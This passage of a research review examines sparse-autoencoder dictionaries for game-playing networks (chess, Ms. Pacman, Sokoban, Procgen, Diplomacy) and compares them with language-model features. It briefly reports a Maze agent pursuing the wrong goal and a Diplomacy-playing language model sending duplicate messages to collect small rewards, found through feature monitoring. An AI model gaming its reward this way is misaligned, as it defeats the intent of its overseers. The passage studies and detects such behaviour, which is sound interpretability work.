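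On standard chess positions, the concept vectors detected the six concepts with 77 to 86 per cent accuracy. They beat logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe, by 4 to 7 percentage points on every concept. These results support Schut and colleagues' claim that the method can find good vectors when labels are available, but they don't validate the vectors found without labels.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested 240 positions from Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. Accuracy fell for all six concepts, and they conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. They describe the drop as 10 to 20 per cent, but their figures show falls of 4 to 11 points for the concept vectors. They had not fitted these vectors on Chess960 positions, so part of the fall may come from the vectors instead of the network. Accuracy was also low when they fitted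 vectors to Chess960 alone, but 40 positions per concept is very little data for vectors with 1,024 entries.

In the deeper layers, accuracy for human concepts dropped from around 80 per cent to between 50 and 65 per cent. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards "alien" representations. This fits Schut and colleagues' decision to look for new concepts near the end of AlphaZero's network. But a late layer may also discard facts about the position once they are no longer needed to choose a move, so the drop is not evidence that unknown concepts have replaced known ones. Dictionaries for OthelloGPT similarly had fewer features for single squares in its later layers.

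Outside researchers cannot repeat the extraction on AlphaZero because its code and games are proprietary, but they could try it on Leela Chess Zero. The human study is easier to repeat because Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles they used. Another group could give them to more grandmasters and include the missing control without access to AlphaZero.

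## Dictionaries for reinforcement-learning policies in mazes and video games

Most agents trained by reinforcement learning play mazes, puzzles or arcade games, which have no experts who can judge a concept as grandmasters can in chess. Few studies have trained sparse dictionaries on these agents. They consist of two papers by a school student, a master's project, a short report on a single agent, and an appendix to a paper about planning, and together they cover four games. Most of this is student work or preliminary reporting with no sign of peer review, so the evidence is much thinner than for Othello and chess. The maze-solving transformers that Spies and colleagues studied are a separate case, because they were trained to predict written solutions and never received a reward.

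### What changes when a network learns from reward

Many of these agents receive the game as an image and process it with convolutional layers. Like AlphaZero's, these layers output a vector of channels at each location, and researchers usually treat each location as a separate input to the SAE. A 10×10 grid with 32 channels gives 100 vectors of 32 numbers at every step. Because the same dictionary applies everywhere, each feature has a strength at each location, and researchers can draw these strengths as a map over the game board. The SAE cannot combine channels from different locations, so it finds a pattern that spans several squares only if the network has already gathered the information at one location.

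The activation vectors are also short. OthelloGPT has 512 dimensions for the whole board, whereas a small policy may have 32 channels for each square. In a box-pushing puzzle, the basic facts about a square are whether it holds a wall, a box, a target or the agent, and in which direction a box or the agent will next leave it. The network could give each of these dozen or so facts its own channel, which would leave little superposition for an SAE to undo.

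A policy's dictionary learns from the states that the policy reaches, whereas a language model's dictionary learns from text that people wrote. If an agent always clears the left half of a maze first, "on the right" and "late in the game" are true in the same frames, and the data gives no basis for separating them. Comparisons between agents have a similar problem because each agent produces different frames.

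Finally, there is no text to label the features with. A reader can often guess what a language-model feature means from the passages that activate it, but a video frame shows everything on the screen, so many descriptions fit the same set of frames. Some researchers use the outcome of an attempt as a label. In robotics, for example, *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trains 2,048 features on 500 attempts by a robot policy and looks for features associated with success or failure. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) also applies an SAE to policies that follow natural-language instructions.

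### Ms. Pacman

Coleman DuPlessie wrote two papers, in 2024 and 2025, through PRIMES, an MIT research programme for school students. For the first, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie trained an SAE on an agent that plays the Atari game Ms. Pacman. The player collects points in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and can briefly eat the ghosts after picking up a power-up.

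The agent is a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. It has fewer than 880,000 parameters, receives the screen as an image, and chooses among nine joystick positions every fifth frame. DuPlessie trained it for 20,000 games. The game had a 25 per cent chance of repeating the previous action instead of the chosen one, which made it harder to memorise a fixed sequence. The trained agent scored 2,227 points on average and often failed to evade ghosts that were easy to avoid.

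The SAE was trained on a further 20,000 games. Its input is a layer of 512 neurons near the output, after the convolutional layers, so its features have no location on the screen. It has 2,048 features and keeps the 50 largest on each frame. If only a linear step separates this layer from the output, multiplying a feature's direction by the output matrix gives the feature's effect on the output for each of the nine joystick positions. This effect is proportional to the feature's strength.

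One of the two features DuPlessie discusses, feature 55, is active on 1.05 per cent of frames, when the player moves left along the bottom of the screen. It favours moving up or continuing left, and discourages turning back. This effect is sensible, but the description may be too simple. If the agent usually follows this route at the same stage of the game, the feature could equally track which points the agent has collected. Starting the agent at the same place with a different set of points left would separate these explanations.

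Feature 1410 is active on 2.39 per cent of frames, when the player is losing the last life. Recognising these frames reduces a DQN's training error, because the network learns by predicting future reward and the correct prediction here is zero for every action. DuPlessie says the concept brings the network no benefit because the agent's actions no longer matter, but that only explains why it can't raise the score. A single neuron that responded to the death animation would produce the same feature, and the paper does not compare features with neurons, so DuPlessie's conclusion that the network must store the feature in superposition does not follow.

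### Dead features and agents' scores

About 80 per cent of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 1,000 games. This left about 410 live features. Since 50 are active at a time, the average live feature is active on about 12 per cent of frames. DuPlessie considers features active on more than 10 per cent of frames unlikely to be interpretable, although a few very common features may account for much of the 12 per cent average.

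*Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness* (DuPlessie) then trained 24 DQNs on the same game, each with its own SAE of the same size. Between 70 and 85 per cent of the features were dead, this time over 2,500 games per network. In 17 of the 24 SAEs, there were fewer live features than neurons in the layer. The networks' average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411 points, and the best networks tended to have a moderate number of live features. A quadratic function of the live-feature count explained 33 per cent of the variation in scores (p = 0.015).

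DuPlessie suggests that the SAEs may capture the "true" number of features the game requires. If so, the number of live features should stay about the same regardless of the dictionary's size or how many features may be active at once. The paper reports only one setting. The count may also reflect training problems. DuPlessie mentions resampling, which restarts dead features during training, as an improvement in earlier work, but does not describe using it.

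The link between live features and score may have a simpler explanation, because each network supplied its own frames. An agent that dies early sees only part of the game, so features for the rest of it cannot become active. This could explain why the weakest agents had few live features, but not why some weak agents had many. Running all 24 networks on the same frames would remove this difference in data. The count is not needed to predict performance, since the games used to count live features also give the average score.

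Feature 63 in the second paper illustrates the labelling problem. It is active when the player is heading for a power-up in the top-right corner and, less often, when the player can eat a ghost in the upper right. DuPlessie considers this a failure of the SAE and is puzzled by it, because the dictionary has plenty of unused features that could separate the two meanings. But both situations involve something valuable to the upper right of the player, so the feature may have a single meaning that DuPlessie did not consider.

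DuPlessie judged features by eye, counting a feature as interpretable if the frames that activated it had something in common and its effect on the actions made sense for those frames. The second paper reports that most features of moderate frequency are interpretable and that "a large minority" are not, but gives no counts. DuPlessie used no independent raters and did not compare the features with neurons or with an untrained network, but did publish pictures of every live feature of one SAE, so others can check the labels. Neither paper tests the suggestion that researchers could use the features to control how the agent plays.

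### Adding the action to the autoencoder's loss

The Game of Hidden Rules provides better labels because the experimenter knows the rule that the agent must work out. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* uses boards with nine objects, which the agent must place in four buckets. The game accepts or rejects each move according to a rule that the agent is never told. Under the first rule, circles, stars, squares and triangles belong in buckets 0, 1, 2 and 3 respectively; under the second, they belong in buckets 1, 3, 0 and 2. No shape has the same bucket under both rules, so a single attempt can reveal which rule applies.

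The agent is a 6-layer transformer with 256 dimensions. It first learned from successful moves that a program had generated, then from reward in 10,000 games. Its weights were fixed during the analysis, so it could adapt within a game only by using the record of earlier moves. In the examples shown, it tries one rule and switches to the other after a rejection. The study does not report how often it does this.

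The SAE learned from the vectors at the points where the agent chooses a column, a row and a bucket. Its loss has an extra term:

‖**ĥ** − **h**‖² + β(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ) + 0.1 × ‖G(**z**) − **ℓ**‖²

Here **h** is the agent's activation vector, **ĥ** is its reconstruction, and **z** is the list of feature activations. The vector **ℓ** holds the agent's scores for its possible actions, and G is a linear layer that predicts these scores from **z**.

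The extra term matters because reconstruction error measures the size of what is missing, not its importance. Suppose a component of length 0.5 determines the choice between two buckets, while the rest of the vector has length 10. Leaving out the small component adds only 0.25 to the reconstruction error, which may be less than the sparsity penalty for another feature. If the omission also shifts two action scores by 3 each, the new term adds 0.1 × (9 + 9) = 1.8, which pushes the SAE to keep the component. Zhang similarly trained Othello dictionaries to preserve the model's predictions.

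The same term can bias the evaluation. The study scores features against the four shapes and four buckets that the agent can choose. Training rewards features that help predict the action, which includes the bucket, so features may match the buckets because of this reward. Shape is a better test because the agent selects an object by its coordinates and never outputs its shape, but shape and bucket are closely related under either rule.

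To score a concept, the study selects every feature whose precision for it exceeds a threshold, then measures how often at least one of them is active when the concept is present. The first column of results averages this recall over thresholds from 0.30 to 0.98. The other two columns use a threshold of 0.8.

| Concepts | Average recall | Recall at 0.8 | Precision of the pooled features at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
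| Chosen shape | 0.824 | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Chosen bucket | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.513 |

The pooled features for buckets have perfect recall but a precision of only 51 per cent. Each selected feature has a precision of at least 80 per cent, but the features make different mistakes, which add up when they are pooled. A detector that is always active would also have perfect recall, with a precision of about 25 per cent if the agent chose the four buckets equally often. The pooled features for shapes miss more cases but raise fewer false alarms.

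The study does not report training an SAE with the weight of the action-prediction term set to zero, a simple change that would show how much of the match comes from that term. It also reports no scores for linear probes, individual neurons or an untrained agent.

The scored concepts do not include the agent's guess about the rule. One feature is active when the agent begins a game by sending a circle to bucket 1, a move that succeeds about half the time. This fits the strategy of trying one rule first, but the feature may only represent the move, since the bucket and the rule carry the same information for any single shape. A feature that is active under one rule for all four shapes, but only after the agent has received feedback, would be stronger evidence. If that feature represents the agent's guess, turning it off should make the agent forget which rule applies.

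### Sokoban, where single channels did better

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid of walls and floors. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network with 1.29 million parameters on about two billion game steps. The network has three recurrent layers, which carry information from one move to the next and run three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels for every square of a 10×10 board.

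The network stores a plan in a stricter sense than the chess features did. A linear probe at each square predicted which way a box would next leave that square, with over 90 per cent accuracy up to 50 steps ahead. Shifting the activations along the probe's directions changed the agent's action as intended in 49 per cent of cases. The figure was 82.5 per cent when Taufeeque and colleagues counted a case as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked.

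In an appendix, they describe searching for features with TopK SAEs trained on the 32 numbers at each square. They tried dictionaries of 512 to 2,048 features, with 4 to 16 active at a time, and kept SAEs that explained over 90 per cent of the variance and had features that looked interpretable. They then compared these features with the network's own channels. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for the last layer, including those for three of the four moves. The channel's score for "down" is calculated from its precision and recall.

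| Property | Channel | SAE feature | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 97.8 | 98.0 | – |
| Unsolved targets and boxes | 92.8 | 90.7 | – |
| Solved targets | 93.0 | 91.6 | – |
| Next move is down | 88.7 | 87.6 | 91.9 |
| Next move is left | 85.1 | 76.2 | 85.0 |
| Next move is right | 91.7 | 85.8 | 92.2 |

Every interpretable SAE feature identified already had a matching channel. For the four moves, the SAE features scored 5.9 percentage points lower on average than the channels. A single channel also did about as well as a probe that used all the channels, which suggests that the network represented these properties with little superposition.

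The SAE separated two meanings that share one channel of the network. High values of channel 7 mark unsolved targets and boxes, and low values mark solved targets. SAE feature activations cannot be negative, so the dictionary used a different feature for each meaning. The separate features may be easier to read, but one could find the same distinction by looking at both high and low values of the channel.

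The comparison is somewhat unfair to the dictionary because it uses only one feature. The feature for "left" has a precision of 96.1 per cent and a recall of 63.2 per cent, compared with 85.5 and 84.6 per cent for the channel. Other features may detect the remaining left moves, since a dictionary at least 16 times as wide as its input could split one property across several features. Pooling these features, as the board reconstruction score does for chess, would show whether the dictionary as a whole matches the channel.

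Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later studied the same network without a dictionary in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They inspected all 96 channels, labelled 75 of them, and identified 59 that represent the future paths of boxes or the agent. Erasing what these 59 channels had carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of solved puzzles by 57.6 percentage points, compared with 10.5 for the other 37 channels. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which still lowered the share by 41.3 points.

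Editing the channels changed the agent's action as intended in 86.3 per cent of cases for box movements and 53.2 per cent for agent movements, compared with 82.5 and 20.7 per cent for editing along probe directions. Because the channels were interpretable, Taufeeque and colleagues could also interpret the weights between them, and they found weights that extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Strengthening these weights by a factor of 1.4 helped the agent solve a 40×40 puzzle, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards. The same pattern appeared in four other networks that they trained.

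The network's design is one likely reason its channels are readable. Recurrent layers of this type multiply each channel separately by numbers that determine what to remember and what to forget, so a plan stored in a few channels would be easier to keep or erase than one spread over many. A policy without such layers may therefore be harder to read.

### Heist and the maze policy in Procgen

Procgen is a set of 16 video games that generate new levels automatically. In one of them, Heist, the agent collects up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red), opens the matching locks and takes a gem. A master's project trained a network with five convolutional layers on this game and then trained SAEs on two of the layers, with four times as many features as channels. The network performed almost as well when the SAEs' reconstructions replaced the activations.

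The SAEs revealed no structure beyond what the channels already showed. The same channels responded to every key and to the gem, but at different strengths, and so did the SAE features. The project concluded that the network uses shared channels and that the pattern is not a result of superposition.

That conclusion depends on how sparse the SAEs were. Two features can copy a channel exactly, one for its positive values and one for its negative values. Copying a 32-channel layer therefore takes 64 features, and a dictionary four times as wide as the layer has 128. An SAE that mostly copied the channels would reproduce their patterns and explain almost all the variance, as these SAEs did. The published summary does not give the number of active features, so it is hard to tell how far the sparsity penalty prevented copying.

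The project's clearest results came from changing the layers directly. With all three keys and the gem within reach, the agent went for the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first in 94 per cent of trials. Negative activations marked the regions that the agent still had to visit. When the researchers set the activations in three of four regions to zero, the agent went to the fourth. This experiment is better evidence about the network than the edits to single channels and SAE features, because zero is within the normal range and most of those edits needed strengths far above normal.

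Research on Maze, another Procgen game, has relied on channels and steering vectors. In the game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The network was trained on mazes with the cheese near the top-right corner, and when the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse often still heads for that corner. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023) collects posts on this network, including one on a "top-right vector" that sends the mouse to the corner when researchers add it to the activations. In other work on the network, researchers identified channels that track the cheese and changed where the mouse went by editing them.

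In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) examined maps of the network's channels and saliency maps, which show how much each part of the image influences the output. In the first of the network's 15 convolutional layers, channels responded to walls, paths and corners. In slightly deeper layers, some channels responded near the mouse, but none that they examined responded only to the cheese.

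Trim and Grayston also tested what attracts the mouse. In a maze without cheese, the network gave moving up a probability of over 80 per cent. To distinguish a preference for going up from a preference for the corner, they built a maze in which the path towards the corner led left, and the network chose left with 96 per cent probability. In another maze, with the cheese in the bottom left, it moved right with 69 per cent probability. To check whether the corner was an intermediate goal on the way to the cheese, they placed the mouse there, and the probability of moving left, towards the cheese, was below 10 per cent. Each test uses one maze, so the results illustrate the behaviour but don't measure how common it is.

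This network would be a good place to test dictionaries because researchers already have directions to compare with the learned features. They could train an SAE on the layer where the top-right vector works and check whether any feature points the same way. They could then add that feature and the vector at matched strengths in many mazes, and compare how often each sends the mouse to the corner without making it walk into walls.

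## Whether game features are easier to interpret than language features

Researchers call a feature interpretable after showing quite different things about it. Four meanings of the word matter for comparing games with language:

1. Agreement: people who look at the inputs that activate the feature independently give it the same meaning.
2. Prediction: a rule or a written description predicts, on new inputs, when the feature is active.
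3. Control: switching the feature off or amplifying it changes the network's behaviour as the description implies.
4. Usefulness: knowing about the feature helps someone do a task.

A feature's label can correctly predict the effect of amplifying the feature but misdescribe what activates it. In the chess transcript model, amplifying the features labeled as check made king moves more likely, as expected. But these features were almost never active without the plus sign that marks check in the notation, so they were not detecting check itself.

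In language models, prediction and control are only weakly related. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and scored each on both. For prediction, a language model described each feature and then used the description to guess which texts activated it. For control, they amplified features while the model answered instructions, and a judge rated whether the answer showed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's τ) was 0.30, which means that if two of the SAEs are picked at random, the one with the better descriptions also steers better about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The correlation disappeared when they kept only the features that most changed the model's next-token probabilities. The scores are averages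 over many features, so they don't show whether the best-described features within one SAE steer better.

### Why games might be easier, and why they might be harder

Game features are easier to check because a program can compute without error whether a knight is on f3 in a million positions, and a researcher can set up a second position that differs only in that knight. For a language feature with a label like "harmful requests", people or another language model have to judge each text. The rules of a game are also short. A network trained on random legal games of Othello only has to learn these rules, and OthelloGPT learns them with 25 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the language model in most of the studies below.

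Exact game states and short rules help mainly with prediction, especially when the network doesn't need to play well. A game's rules specify which moves are legal, but not which are good. Even in Othello, the share of features with a near-perfect rule fell steeply with depth in Zhang's model, although facts missing from the list may explain some of the fall.

One argument that game features are harder to interpret is that they may not correspond to anything people have words for. Passages that activate a language feature are made of words, so a reader can often find the feature's name in them. Twenty chess positions that activate a feature may share dozens of properties, and the relevant one may have no name. Players have words for pins and forks because these patterns recur in human games and are simple enough to teach. Schut and colleagues could describe AlphaZero's queen retreat to c1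 only with a rough phrase about manoeuvres that span the board.

Game features also have fewer qualified judges than language features. Any fluent reader can tell whether a passage is about watermelons, but it takes a strong player to tell whether 20 positions share a tactical idea. Only three players rated the Leela features.

Game features can also be hard to interpret because an engine's estimate of who is winning depends on the whole board. Suppose that 40 facts each move the estimate by a point or two and partly cancel out. A feature for their sum would have an exact meaning, but describing it accurately would require listing all 40 facts and their weights. Someone looking at the positions would probably label it "White is better", which is true but explains little.

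Language models also have features that depend on a lot of context, such as one that tracks the tone of a long document, but the usual evaluations tend to leave them out. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested only features that were active at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and stayed active when the text was cut to 10 tokens on either side of the activating token. These two conditions excluded 79 per cent of the features in dictionaries with about a million features. Language features may therefore seem easy to interpret partly because the tested ones need little context.

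### Two chess features under the four meanings

The Leela network that Lin and colleagues studied has features resembling "own pawn here" and "a check that forces the loss of a rook". The second is active on the player's own rook or queen when the opponent could win that piece with a check that forces the king to move.

| Meaning | "Own pawn here" | "A check that forces the loss of a rook" |
|---|---|---|
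| Agreement | Anyone who knows the pieces | Only players who see the follow-up |
| Prediction | One look at the square | A short search; the rule's precision was 71.5% and its recall 11.6% |
| Control | Removing the feature had nearly the same effect as removing the pawn | No reported test |
| Usefulness | Little in an engine, which receives the board as input | Could warn a player about a threat; untested |

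The pawn feature does well on control because chess allowed Lin and colleagues to make an exact comparison between removing the pawn itself and removing only its feature. The comparison is less exact in a language model because deleting a word from a sentence also changes the grammar and the position of every later word.

The rook feature is harder to define. Suppose White has a king on e1 and a rook on h1 with nothing between them, and a black rook gives check from a1. If White can neither capture the black rook nor block the check, the king must leave the row and Black takes the rook on h1. But if a white bishop on g2 guards h1, White recaptures and the players have only traded rooks. A program has to decide whether that counts as losing the rook, and how many moves ahead to look. Low recall can therefore mean that the feature misses cases or that the program's definition differs from the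 network's.

A fair language counterpart to "own pawn here" is a feature for a particular word, since the input contains both, and such features should be easy to interpret in either domain. A counterpart to the lost-rook feature might be "this sentence contradicts an earlier one". People could argue about borderline cases of both, but a programmer can define a lost rook in code and label a million positions, while nobody can do this reliably for contradictions. Exact states therefore help games most with features of middling difficulty, which a program can label but which are not simply copies of the input.

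Comparing how easy game and language features are to interpret covers only the features that a dictionary has found. The coverage scores for the chess transcript model imply that many facts as simple as "own pawn here" had no single feature that detected them well.

### Random baselines for language dictionaries

Karvonen and colleagues tested their board scores by training dictionaries on a network with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained network and makes part of the dictionary random instead. If a score measures whether dictionary training found meaningful features, a partly random dictionary should score much worse than a fully trained one.

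The study begins with artificial data, where the true features are known. Each input is a 100-dimensional sum of about 20 features drawn from a set of 3,200, and each SAE learns a dictionary of exactly 3,200 features. When all the true features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67 per cent of the variance. When some features were far more common than others, as in real networks, TopK recovered 43 per cent, still far more than the other three types of SAE. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common ones. A dictionary like this trained on a chess network might learn that the king has castled but miss rare tactics.

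For the main test, the study trained dictionaries of 73,728 features, with about 160 active at a time, on layer 12 of Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. One baseline froze the decoder, so each feature kept a random direction. Another froze the encoder's weights, which mostly determine when each feature is active. A third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, let each direction change but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs.

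| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Classifying texts with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

On a prediction test like the one Wang and colleagues used, the fully trained dictionary scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. The paper's conclusion that its baselines match trained SAEs is too strong, because no single baseline comes close on every measure. The summary figures of 0.69 for classification and 0.73 for editing come from two different baselines. Across the layers and models tested, the trained dictionaries also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on classification and 20 of 30 on editing.

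The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it looks. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore turn a soft-frozen direction a long way towards a real feature. According to the paper's calculation, the chance that any starting point has a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature is practically zero, but this rules out only a close match.

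The frozen decoder is better evidence. Its directions are random, yet it classified texts nearly as well as a trained dictionary, though it did much worse at editing facts. This makes sense because the encoder could still learn when each feature should be active, which is all that classification depends on, while editing also depends on the direction the feature writes. In language models, then, a good classification score is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the network's own directions.

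The chess and Othello studies have not reported a frozen baseline, in which the dictionary's directions stay random. Measuring coverage and board reconstruction for a frozen dictionary on the chess transcript model would show whether these board scores distinguish learned directions from random ones any better than the language scores do.

### Features that miss cases

Feature descriptions usually come from the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, which leave out inputs that fit the same pattern but don't activate it. Tian and colleagues measured how often features miss such inputs, without writing descriptions. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 short texts that activate it and asked for 10 new texts of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

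They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma-2-2B. Of the 1,347 features with a prediction score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts were fair examples, people compared them with the originals without knowing which were which. They judged 79 per cent of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent for genuine examples. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of a million.

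The recall of the Leela features is far lower than these sensitivity figures, but the two measures differ. Recall is measured over every case that satisfies a person's rule, while sensitivity is measured only over cases that resemble the feature's own examples. If the lost-rook feature detects only rooks lost to a bishop's check on a long diagonal, its recall for the broader rule would be low, but its sensitivity could still be high.

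The same measurement would be easy to make in chess. A program could take positions that activate a feature, move a few pieces not involved in the tactic, confirm by search that the tactic still works, and count how often the feature stays active. A low rate would mean that the feature is unreliable, and a high rate would mean that the rule was too broad.

### Whether the language benchmarks can be trusted

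Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures in *SAEBench*, the standard test suite for language dictionaries. Chanin ran each measure five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked the scores during training, and compared three measures with the ground truth on synthetic data.

Two measures of control, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, failed. Both switch off the features most associated with a concept and record how classifiers trained on the activations change, rather than how the model's behaviour changes. Spurious correlation removal tests whether this removes an unwanted cue, such as gender in a classifier for professions. A perfect dictionary, built from the true features, scored lower on it than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether the damage stays confined to one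 concept. When 500 features were switched off, scores on both measures fell as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse.

Measures based on classification did better. The most reliable one uses 113 tasks and could detect a difference of less than 0.01 between two SAEs. But nearly every measure was poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. Across four variants of one design, only 7 of 34 measures showed a difference clearly greater than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

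The prediction score was repeatable. Two single runs had to differ by about 0.016 before the difference was reliable, so the gap of 0.02 between trained and soft-frozen dictionaries may be real, if the same threshold applies to them. However, Chanin could not check whether a higher prediction score means a better dictionary, because the score only works for features that a language model can describe in words, and the artificial features have no such meaning.

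Games could provide the missing check. A language model could describe Othello features from the positions that activate them, and a program could compare each description with the best-matching rule on a large sample of new positions. If wrong descriptions often scored well, the benchmark would be at fault. The test would not show which features are the network's own, because Bloom's objection to Huben still applies and a feature may match a human rule by merging several directions.

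### Language features for a game of negotiation

Researchers can also interpret a game with a dictionary made for language. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for Diplomacy, in which seven players control major powers and compete for territory. In the version it uses, players also negotiate in written messages and may break their promises.

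Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B, a large language model, to play by rewarding it mainly for gaining territory. They compared two training runs, one that improved and one that stalled. They fed the player's transcripts to another model, Gemma 3 27B, which already had a dictionary of 262,000 features, instead of training a dictionary on the player itself. The features therefore describe the text the player wrote and don't directly show how its network produced that text, so the study could not edit the player's network to test whether the features control its play.

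The researchers measured whether each feature's activity in the player's own text rose or fell over the 25 training steps. A language model then labelled the features that changed most, rated how interesting they were, and grouped those with similar labels. One group corresponded to a habit of playing France as Napoleon, with royal titles, which became much more common around step 13. For comparison, other language models summarised the transcripts directly and proposed hypotheses about what had changed.

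Three experts on language models that play Diplomacy rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them. Separately, three language models guessed which of two short excerpts came from later in training, with and without seeing a hypothesis. The last column counts the hypotheses that significantly improved their guesses.

| Source of the hypothesis | Rated interpretable | Rated helpful | Improved the guesses |
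|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries by a language model | 0.86 | 0.90 | 3 of 14 |
| Groups of features | 0.83 | 0.85 | 26 of 29 |
| Single features | 0.72 | 0.63 | 9 of 20 |

The hypotheses that experts preferred were the least useful for guessing, partly because summaries describe strategy over a whole game, such as growing hostility to Germany, which a 250-token excerpt seldom shows.

The guessing test also favours features. To test a hypothesis that a behaviour became more common, Yan and colleagues took the later excerpt from text that showed the behaviour and chose the earlier one at random. A judge who could recognise the behaviour would then answer correctly even if it had not become more common. When they chose both excerpts at random, the average improvement for features fell from 8.0 points to 7.0, which partly answers this concern. Their main results do not give the number of significant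 hypotheses with random excerpts.

People found the features harder to use. In a second study, 32 participants gave 277 responses on 18 hypotheses. Telling them that the player increasingly divided the map into spheres of influence raised their accuracy by 52 points, and the Napoleon hypothesis raised it by 35. The hypothesis about switching to foreign languages lowered it by 28 points, although it had raised the language models' accuracy by 34. Several of the pairs shown to people contained no foreign text. With about 15 responses per hypothesis, a change of 28 points is roughly four answers, so the results for single hypotheses are very uncertain.

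Yan and colleagues then added ten hypotheses from the feature groups to the instructions of an untrained copy of Qwen3. It scored 43.65 on average as France, compared with 38.20 without them, a gain they report as 14.2 per cent (p = 0.006). The paper describes ten games in each condition, but the reported *t* of 2.91 follows from the printed means and standard deviations only if there were twenty in each. With ten, *t* would be about 2.06 and the result would be borderline significant. The control player received no extra advice, so the gain does not show that the dictionary's hypotheses help more than ten ordinary strategy tips.

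The features were more clearly useful for monitoring. One feature, which tracked the correct use of a command to end a phase, separated the good run from the bad one at step 6, three steps before their rewards diverged. Another showed that the player was sending duplicate messages, which earned a small reward, and a related feature showed that it had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A text search confirmed both habits. The diary entries are a good example of features helping with discovery, because someone would have had to suspect the duplicates to search for them.

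### What a direct comparison would have to control

No published study appears to have applied the same test to game features and language features for any of the four meanings. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) uses SAEs trained on general text to test precisely defined hypotheses about a board game that language models learned to play, but it does not compare game features with ordinary language features.

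Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, apply one training method to both game-playing policies and language models, but they measure mainly reconstruction rather than interpretability. The last step of these networks multiplies the activations by a matrix that amplifies some directions much more than others. Xiao and Wilson trained SAEs with and without this amplification. Removing it improved reconstruction of the output scores in the game policies, but in three language models, keeping it gave better reconstruction in 17 of 18 settings. Using the same training setup in both domains may therefore favour one of them.

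Existing results for games and language differ in too many other ways to compare directly. Gemma-2-2B is far larger than the Othello and chess transcript models. The language studies above mostly use a middle layer, whereas Zhang's results cover every layer and change greatly with depth. Cao and colleagues' Othello dictionaries had about 220 features active in 512 dimensions, compared with 160 in 2,304 for the Gemma dictionaries. The Leela dictionaries are sparser than either, with 30 active on each square in 1,024 dimensions.

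The scores also come from different judges and can't be converted into each other. Chess players rated Leela features from 1 to 5, while a language model guessed which texts would activate Gemma's features. Using a language model for both would not fully solve this, since a low score in chess could mean that the model is bad at chess. Lin and colleagues also wrote rules for 21 hand-picked features, whereas the language studies drew features at random and then filtered them.

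OthelloGPT was trained on random games in which neither player tried to win, so its features can show at most that move legality is easy to describe. The closest language equivalent would be a model trained on random strings from an artificial grammar, rather than on books and websites.

A fairer comparison could start with the chess transcript model and Pythia-70m, a small language model that also has 512 dimensions and also learned from human-produced text. Researchers would train the same type of SAE on a middle layer of each model, with the same number of features active, and draw 200 working features at random from each. Chess players who are also fluent readers would label all 400. The researchers would test each label on new inputs sampled at their natural frequency and compare the results with those from frozen dictionaries for both models. They would separately score features that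 only copy the input, such as a word or the piece that has just moved. They would also ask the labellers to predict the effect of switching off each feature, then test those predictions. If the labels predicted when features activate better for chess than for language, but the labellers predicted the effects of switching features off no better, the advantage would come from having exact labels. There would then be little reason to think that the chess network itself was easier to understand.
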